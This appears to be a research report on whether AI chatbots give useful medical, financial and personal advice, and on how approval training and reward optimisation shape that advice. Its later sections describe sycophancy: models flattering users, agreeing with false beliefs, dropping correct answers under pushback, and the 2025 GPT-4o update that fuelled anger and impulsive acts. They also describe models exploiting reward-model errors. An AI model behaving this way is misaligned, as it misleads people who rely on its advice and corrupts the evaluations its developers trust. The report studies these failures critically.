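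The control group also had good sources. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that health care is so expensive and hard to get that a chatbot is often better than the alternatives, and much better than nothing. The Oxford trial didn't include a group with no help, so it can't refute this. But searching the web may not help people much either. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which only a small fraction of people changed their diagnosis or their choice of care after an internet search.

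A more serious objection is that all three models date from 2024. OpenAI told KIOS that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since dealt with some of the problems. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this would necessarily help users.

In the trial, the control group was more likely than the people using a model to name the serious "red flag" conditions, but no more likely to choose the right action. This only partly supports the warning from Rebecca Payne, one of the doctors on the team, who said in the University of Oxford's announcement that asking a model about symptoms can be dangerous. On this evidence, asking GPT-4o in 2024 was about as risky as looking the symptoms up.

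### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

Nobody can say yet, because no one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with models from 2025 or 2026. According to Newsmax, the Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time. A trial in China may provide an answer sooner. The registry record in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants, who used either an AI model or an ordinary internet search to look for health information. Huazhong University of Science and Technology finished the trial in July 2025 but doesn't appear to have published its findings.

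Several studies of newer systems address related questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they presented each of 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions and compared the 960 replies with the judgement of three doctors. KIOS reports that ChatGPT Health treated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble judging how long a patient could safely wait.

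No patients took part in that test, so it measures the model alone. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that it designed ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions, not for single replies to a finished case. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the Oxford participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and this didn't improve their decisions. The option of a longer conversation therefore isn't much reassurance by itself.

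Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but in up to six conversations they stepped in with a correction or an addition. Because every patient used the chatbot, the study can't show whether it improved anyone's decisions.

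### Chatbots that ask the questions

In an ordinary chat, the user decides what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and the information a model needs the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history instead of leaving the patient to decide what to mention. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

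*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms through Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. The basic version's only instruction was to stick to health, and the user led the conversation. Two versions worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and the other two chose their own questions. Each version ended by suggesting possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted it as correct if one of its top five matched the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a health professional.

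The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one, and each was significantly better. The standard questions led to a correct list 77.5% of the time and the chatbot's own questions 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, the chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations but couldn't ask questions themselves.

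Instructing the basic version to interview the user first made it more accurate, even though it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by the time the study ended in April 2026. Developers could therefore reduce the problem of missing information without waiting for a more capable model.

But the study measured only the chatbot's diagnosis, not whether anyone chose better care as a result. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's. In the Oxford trial, the larger loss came after the model had named the right condition, and better questions might do little to reduce that loss.

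People seem willing to answer a chatbot's follow-up questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the one that Google had trained to ask for details over the unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rated it more helpful and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, participants valued the chatbot's questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. These findings reflect only what participants thought of the conversations, since the researchers told them not to act on what they read.

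### Exam questions outside medicine

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar loss on ordinary exam questions, though people did benefit from the model's help. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark. In the main study, 650 paid workers answered some questions alone and others after talking to either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

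When the models answered alone, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points on average. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. By this estimate, between a fifth and about a third of the difference in benchmark scores remained when people used the models. The estimate comes from only two models, so it may not hold for others.

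The accuracy gap between GPT-4o and Llama was smaller when people used the models than when the models answered alone. People using GPT-4o got many questions wrong that the model alone got right, and they were less accurate than the model on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. People using Llama were less accurate than the model on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes.

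The exam scores also did not predict well which questions people would get right with a chatbot's help. The correlation was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 0.9 if people had reproduced the model's own performance. Only 34% of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user typing in roughly the original question, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer.

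The researchers examined over 300 conversations in which the user got an exam question wrong even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43% of these conversations and a wrong one in 21%, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a number. In the other 36%, it gave the right answer and the user chose something else. Most of the loss on exam questions therefore occurred before the user had seen a correct answer, whereas more than half of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred after the model had given one. One likely reason for the difference is that a mathematics question has a single answer, while the medical conversations left people to choose among several conditions, most of them wrong.

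Even with these losses, the models helped. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people working alone. People who tried each question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The comparison group partly explains the contrast with the Oxford trial, because the people working alone in ChatBench weren't supposed to look anything up.

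Part of the gap between benchmark scores and users' results is easy to fix. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter. Those scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average, but letting the model answer freely, as it would in a chat, cut the difference to 10. Simulated users can also be improved. After Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations from the study, the correlation between its results and people's results rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

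### Advice about money

The way people ask also seems to affect the financial advice they get. In an article for Stanford's business school, Blumberg (2026) describes research on language models' financial advice. The models mostly advised people to spend less, save more for retirement and buy more shares, which Blumberg considers sound habits. But when women or people who knew less about finance wrote the prompts, the models gave advice that would lead to less wealth.

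This looks like a version of the first failure, in which the model's advice depends on what the person knows to say. It is also unfair, since the people who know least about finance have the most to gain from a good adviser. Blumberg's summary covers what the models recommended, not whether anyone followed the recommendations or ended up richer.

### When people follow the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, went further in their trial of personal advice and asked people what they had done afterwards. In July 2025, participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either to get advice on a personal problem or, in the control group, to chat about hobbies. For the people who got personal advice, the researchers randomly varied whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific steps, and whether they included personal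 details that the participant had supplied. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. This suggests that many people will report following almost any suggestion, which makes the first figure a little less impressive. Nobody checked what they had actually done. Still, 62% of those who described their problem as very severe said they had followed the advice, and the rate hardly changed with how much was at stake.

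The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, health and social life into one well-being score. Just after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower), which isn't surprising after 20 minutes of thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so any average benefit was probably very small.

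People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, whether the advice was personal or about hobbies, so this difference isn't evidence that the personal advice helped. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

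These results don't show that talking to a chatbot is useless, because both groups talked to one. A single conversation is also a small intervention, and three weeks is too short for most career advice to make a difference. Someone who used GPT-4o's suggestions to write a better job application might not hear back before the study ended.

GPT-4o did slightly better when it had more information about the person. Of the participants whose details it had, 77.7% said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. Their well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 higher, which made it equal to the hobby group's.

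The high rate of following is compatible with the Oxford trial, where people often ignored a correct suggestion, because the two trials measured different things. Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial could answer yes if they had followed any one of several suggestions about their own lives, while the Oxford participants had to pick out the right condition from a mixed list. People can be willing to take advice and still be bad at telling which advice is right. But they aren't completely uncritical. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

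### Trials with other outcomes

More sustained use of a specialised app has produced small benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions, in which students used an AI well-being app on about 3.5 days a week. Compared with the control group, their loneliness fell and their sense of belonging rose, but the standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04. The p-values, 0.038 and 0.030, are not strong evidence. The app was also built for well-being, so the results may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

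By contrast, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found benefits from giving up chatbots. Researchers recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then asked some to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and others for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased contact with other people. But participants gave up every use of AI, from writing emails to company in the evening, so we can't tell whether going without its advice contributed to these effects. The trial also included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who valued AI most.

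### What a more capable model could fix

Missing information is probably the easiest of the three failures to fix. A better model could notice what the user has left out and respond more consistently to a "terrible" headache and the "worst headache ever". But high exam scores don't guarantee this, because exam questions usually include the facts needed to answer them. Breda and colleagues greatly improved an old model's results just by changing its instructions, so how developers tell or train a model to behave may matter more here than its general ability.

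Greater capability should also help people use the reply, up to a point. It is hard to pick the right suggestion when two-thirds of them are wrong, and a better model would make fewer wrong ones. It could also explain why one option fits the symptoms and another doesn't. Yet people in ChatBench sometimes rejected a correct answer to a mathematics question, and the simulated clients in PersonaChatBench often couldn't use advice that experts would have graded well. Making models more persuasive would be risky, because people might accept their mistakes too. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as any other.

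It's much harder to say whether a better model would help people who already follow the advice. It might recognise that someone who asks about time management is really exhausted, and suggest something more useful than a new calendar. But advice can't fix some of the things that make people unhappy, such as a shortage of jobs or a partner who won't talk. None of these trials randomly assigned people to an older or newer model and then followed their lives, so there is no direct evidence either way.

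## How does training on human approval change the advice?

Training on human approval makes a model more likely to give replies that people like when they read them. These are often the better replies, because people like accurate and useful advice. But the training can favour a less sound reply if it is more pleasant to read, and can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does nearly every time. In experiments, people rated flattering advice more highly even though it left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. So when raters prefer an older model, it is hard to tell whether its advice is better or just more pleasant to read.

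### From choices to a score

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a reward model on them, which can then give any reply a score. The scores must fit the choices through this formula:

probability that raters choose B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of B − score of A)))

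Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time. A reply that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95%.

Suppose someone asks whether to lend most of their savings to a brother-in-law. Reply A explains what could go wrong and suggests a smaller loan with a written agreement, but it reads a little coldly. Reply B praises the person's generosity and mentions the risk in passing. Out of 10, A deserves 8 for soundness and 5 for warmth, while B deserves 6 and 9. If raters give soundness a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4, the totals are:

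A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

B leads by 0.4, so raters choose it about 60% of the time, even though it is less sound and they care more about soundness than warmth. B's lead in warmth is twice A's lead in soundness, so raters would favor A only if soundness had more than two-thirds of the weight.

The reward model never sees these separate marks. A 60:40 split tells it that B should score about 0.4 higher, but not why.

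The developer then trains the chat model to write replies that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for different replies move away from their original values.

### How a slight preference grows

Training doesn't aim to reproduce the raters' 60:40 split. It aims for a high score, and B has the higher score every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this using the ideal solution to the training problem:

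new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the training, and a weaker penalty for drifting means a larger β. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often, the formula gives these results:

| Training strength (β) | How often the model writes B |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Real training only approximates this formula, but it shifts the model's answers in the same direction. The result also depends on how often the model wrote B before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to about 7%, not 88%. A model that is already confident of the right answer is therefore harder to pull away from it. This is one reason to expect more knowledgeable models to be less affected by this problem.

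Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

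On the remaining prompts, corrections usually scored higher, and selecting the highest-scoring replies made the model less sycophantic. So the same training can improve some answers and worsen others. The problem could well be worse for personal advice, where raters can't look up the right answer, but the researchers tested only factual questions.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so it also makes its own mistakes. A chat model trained hard enough against it will produce replies that score well because of those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They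 then optimised replies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n drafts and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For this method, the gold score closely followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

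where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on things like the reward model's size. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. In that setting, the penalty for drifting worked much like stopping the training early, and did not let the model reach a better gold score at the same distance.

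Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later found, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the model is allowed to drift far enough to use them. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. They also found that the amount of drift developers should allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

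The "true quality" in these experiments is itself a score from another reward model, the gold model. At the top of the curve, a chat model gets the highest score it can from the gold model, and if the gold model scores reply B higher, as the raters did, the best-trained chat model will write reply B. More data would make the reward model better at predicting what raters choose, but it would not bring those choices closer to what is good for the person who asked.

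### What raters' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that difference in real training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from human choices that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. It was correct for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

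Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can enlarge these small effects, as the table above illustrates.

When the researchers optimised replies against Claude 2's reward model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. When each version was used to pick the best of many drafts, the second selected more truthful replies. The original had therefore sometimes scored a less truthful draft above a more truthful one.

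Human approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from models that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. They used multiple-choice questions so they could read off the probability of each answer and separately measure how firmly the model held its answer and how far a user's claim moved it. Counting changed answers mixes these up, because a model that strongly favors the right answer might keep it even if the claim shifted its probabilities as much as those of a less certain model.

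Claims in the question already influenced every model that had only learned to predict text, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. But those models mostly kept their answer when the user simply objected. Every version with post-training gave way to simple objections more often, including versions that had only imitated example answers and had not yet learned from preferences, so approval training can't be the whole cause of this behavior.

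Most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as doubtful ones when the objection named another answer. That looks more like compliance than reconsideration. The models in PersonaChatBench that dropped good advice when a client objected may also have been complying. But Yao and colleagues tested small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a conversation about someone's savings.

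### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is a GPT-4o update that lasted only a few days. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

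Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.2 points. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.1, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

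Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially risky because the person who rates the reply also wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that these ratings make models more sycophantic than strangers' ratings do, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk with each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later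 called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and the new training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in it.

By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it added that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, and acknowledged that personal advice had not been a primary focus even though many people had come to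 use ChatGPT for it.

OpenAI changed several things at once, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without versions of the model that each leave out one change. The episode is still good evidence that user approval and offline test results can both improve while the advice gets worse.

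It says less about the GPT-4o that people missed in August 2025, which was a later version.

### Training models to be warm

Training a model only to be warmer can also make it less accurate, even when no raters choose between replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

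Before this training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards, the error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average relative increase was about 60%.

The gap between the warm and original models tended to be larger when the user was upset or mistaken:

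| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a sign of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them kindly, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

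The abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match the averages for plain questions. That range probably describes the worse combinations of model and message.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. Three of the models were also trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing models to be warm, without the training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

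The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Someone comparing only these scores would usually not have noticed that the warm models had become more likely to agree with a sad person who was wrong.

The rewriting may have caused part of the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a random 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals, so they could have missed some softened corrections, and a model that imitates softened corrections will learn to soften its own. The main tests used questions with known answers, and for personal advice they report only early evidence that warm models affirm users when they shouldn't.

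### How sycophantic advice affects people

Most research on sycophancy measures how often a model agrees with a user, but not how people perceive that agreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for this in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* is an important exception, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both what people thought of sycophantic advice and what they intended to do after reading it.

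The researchers first showed that the behaviour is common. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the forum said the person had. The models still endorsed the user in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of those disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that took one of these two approaches. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the model was sycophantic.

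| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair things | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| I would use this model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher quality ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Training a model on these ratings would reward it for the worse advice, at least in the imagined conflicts, where the forum's verdict gives some standard for judging who was wrong.

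The real conflicts are harder to judge because nobody knows how many of the participants were in the wrong, and someone who behaved well shouldn't necessarily be readier to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from endorsement making them overconfident. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone made peace.

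Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This may explain why people can approve of sycophantic answers even though they say they dislike sycophancy. Surge AI's evaluators objected to flattery when they noticed it, but agreement is much harder to notice when it seems like an impartial opinion.

### Can developers reduce sycophancy and keep the advice useful?

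The most direct remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. If reply B about the brother-in-law was warmer because it endorsed a bad plan, the penalty would be 0.4 points, which is B's lead over A. The two replies would then tie, and the model would write B as often as it did before training. Any sycophancy the model already had, such as the deference that Yao and colleagues found in models without post-training, would therefore remain.

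The penalty also needs a program that can detect agreement. Agreement is fairly easy to detect when a user says that the capital of France is London, but much harder when a reply endorses a bad plan by leaving out the objections. A model might learn to agree in ways that the program misses. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they leave open whether the advice would stay as useful in practice.

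In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026), researchers injected a signal into a model during training and removed it afterwards. With a signal of suitable strength, the model remained less sycophantic on 400 test prompts. Its tendency to refuse harmful requests did not consistently change along with its sycophancy, so developers can't assume that reducing sycophancy will also reduce compliance with harmful requests. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes, but does not test, rewarding truthful disagreement while leaving supportive behaviour alone.

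In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) ask whether warmth training is inherently harmful or whether the harm comes from the examples it uses. They rewrote the training conversations so that the user was disagreeable and the assistant calmed things down while staying warm. The idea is promising because ordinary examples of warmth may mostly involve agreeing with someone. But they studied whether models resist attempts to extract harmful content, not whether they give good advice.

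In Surge AI's comparison, GPT-5 won almost as many votes as GPT-4o while being far less sycophantic, which is a more practical reason for optimism. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how the reduction in sycophancy affected the vote.

### Two readings of an older model's win

When raters prefer an older model's advice to a newer one's, the newer model may have become worse at a skill such as noticing what a person is really asking or explaining a hard choice. Or the older model may have been trained to match raters' tastes more closely, and the newer model's advice may be as good or better.

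Specialists could test both readings by grading the same replies against professional standards. If the newer model lost a skill, they should prefer the older model too. If the older model was only better at pleasing users, its lead should shrink or reverse. In that case, the older model should also do best with users who want support for a bad plan, because it wins by agreeing with them, and have little or no advantage with users who have no plan yet.

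The method that Sharma and colleagues used could help separate the two. Researchers would label each pair of replies for soundness, warmth, agreement with the user, length, format and other features, then predict raters' choices from those labels and from which model wrote which reply. If the older model's advantage disappears once the prediction accounts for agreement, pleasing people probably explains it. If it disappears only when soundness is added, the newer model's advice was worse. Researchers would need many pairs to tell the features' effects apart, because the features overlap. For example, a warm reply often agrees with the user too.

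Asking the newer model for the missing behaviour can also show whether it has lost the ability. GPT-5 held back unwanted advice when given one added instruction, so it had kept the skill but no longer used it by default. A developer can fix a default more easily than a missing ability, but the difference matters less to users, because most of them will never write the instruction.

The strongest evidence would come from what people do after getting advice. If the older model's advice leads to better decisions, raters' preference for it reflects the quality of the advice, even if part of its appeal is charm. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are a useful template because they measured quality ratings and intentions in the same people. Participants rated the sycophantic model higher but were less willing to repair a relationship after using it.

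For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the evidence slightly favors the second reading. Raters in both comparisons found GPT-4o at least slightly more sycophantic, but GPT-5's unwanted advice is a real fault in some conversations, so both readings could be partly true. There may also be little to explain, because GPT-4o's lead was small and, in the Reddit study, seemed to depend partly on how the question was worded.

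### The case for warmth

Good advice can still be warm. People seldom tell an adviser everything at first, and someone who feels judged may well say even less. Missing information was one of the main reasons the models failed in the Oxford trial. Advice also can't improve a decision if nobody wants to read it.

The harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from what the replies endorsed rather than how friendly they sounded. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, half the replies had a warm, human tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair things.

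Warmth may make honesty easier to accept. People generally trusted the model's integrity more when its replies were sycophantic, but the difference was smaller when both the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies were warm. This fits the common experience that people take criticism better from someone who seems to be on their side, but the result was only just statistically significant and needs to be replicated.

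People also seem to distinguish between kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire, tested in four studies, that divides sycophancy into three parts. One part, excitement, was associated with favourable opinions of the AI, but another, obsequiousness, was not. A developer could therefore probably make a model less obsequious without making it less likeable. Excitement is a harder problem because people seem to like it, yet enthusiasm about a bad plan is still bad advice. The paper also reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and warns that making a model more empathetic won't by itself solve sycophancy.

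The warmth experiment tested something different from Cheng and colleagues' study, though their results seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of finished replies and kept their position fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warm, which changed the models' answers as well as their tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this happens because people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model learns both habits together. If so, the remedy is to train on examples that separate the two, such as replies from skilled therapists who disagree kindly.

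In the brother-in-law example, a reply C that gave A's advice in B's tone would deserve 8 for soundness and 9 for warmth. Its total would be 8.4, and raters with the same weights would choose it over B about 77% of the time. Training on their approval would then favour the sound advice, if the model can write C and raters get to compare it with B.

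## How does training on checkable answers or written criteria change the advice?

In experiments, training on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, improved some kinds of conversation and worsened others. Nobody seems to have directly tested its effect on personal advice. Training on written criteria is more promising because the criteria can describe good advice. But a model trained this way learns only what the criteria reward, and they often reward broader answers over finding out what the person needs.

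### How checkable rewards work

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers instead of a reward model. Suppose the problem is to count the ways five people can sit around a round table, treating rotations as the same, which gives 24. The model writes its reasoning and an answer many times, and the program gives each attempt 1 point if its answer is 24 and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. For coding problems, the program scores the model's code by running tests on it.

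GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right answer is therefore 1.73 standard deviations above average, and training pushes the model towards it by that amount. A wrong answer is 0.58 below, and training pushes the model away from it. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the problem.

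Training on checkable answers suits mathematics and code very well. The checking program is cheap to run and consistent, and it gives a wrong answer no credit, however warm or confident the reply.

Now suppose someone asks whether to move in with a partner of eight months. The model can write 16 replies, but it has no stored answer to compare them with. Waiting to see how things turn out wouldn't help much, because the couple can follow only one reply. A program could check that a reply mentions rent and stays under 200 words, but terrible advice could pass both checks.

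*RLVER* (2025) uses a simulated user's emotions as a checkable score for training models in conversation. Models trained this way without thinking first tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you", while those that thought first used more varied language and responded more to the particular situation. The score is consistent, but it is closer to a measure of approval than of good advice because it tracks the simulated user's emotions after a reply.

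### Better at mathematics, but not at personal writing

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, gave an early sign that reasoning training might not help everywhere. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that it solved 44.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with one attempt each, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

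OpenAI also showed people unlabelled replies from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended requests and asked which they preferred. People chose o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that one of these was "personal writing", where people preferred GPT-4o.

Personal writing isn't advice, and raters' preferences are only opinions. The two models also differed in more than their reasoning. Still, a very large gain in mathematics came with no gain, or a small loss, in a task where tone and judgement matter, so it was reasonable to ask whether the training had caused this difference.

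### Does mathematics training carry over to other tasks?

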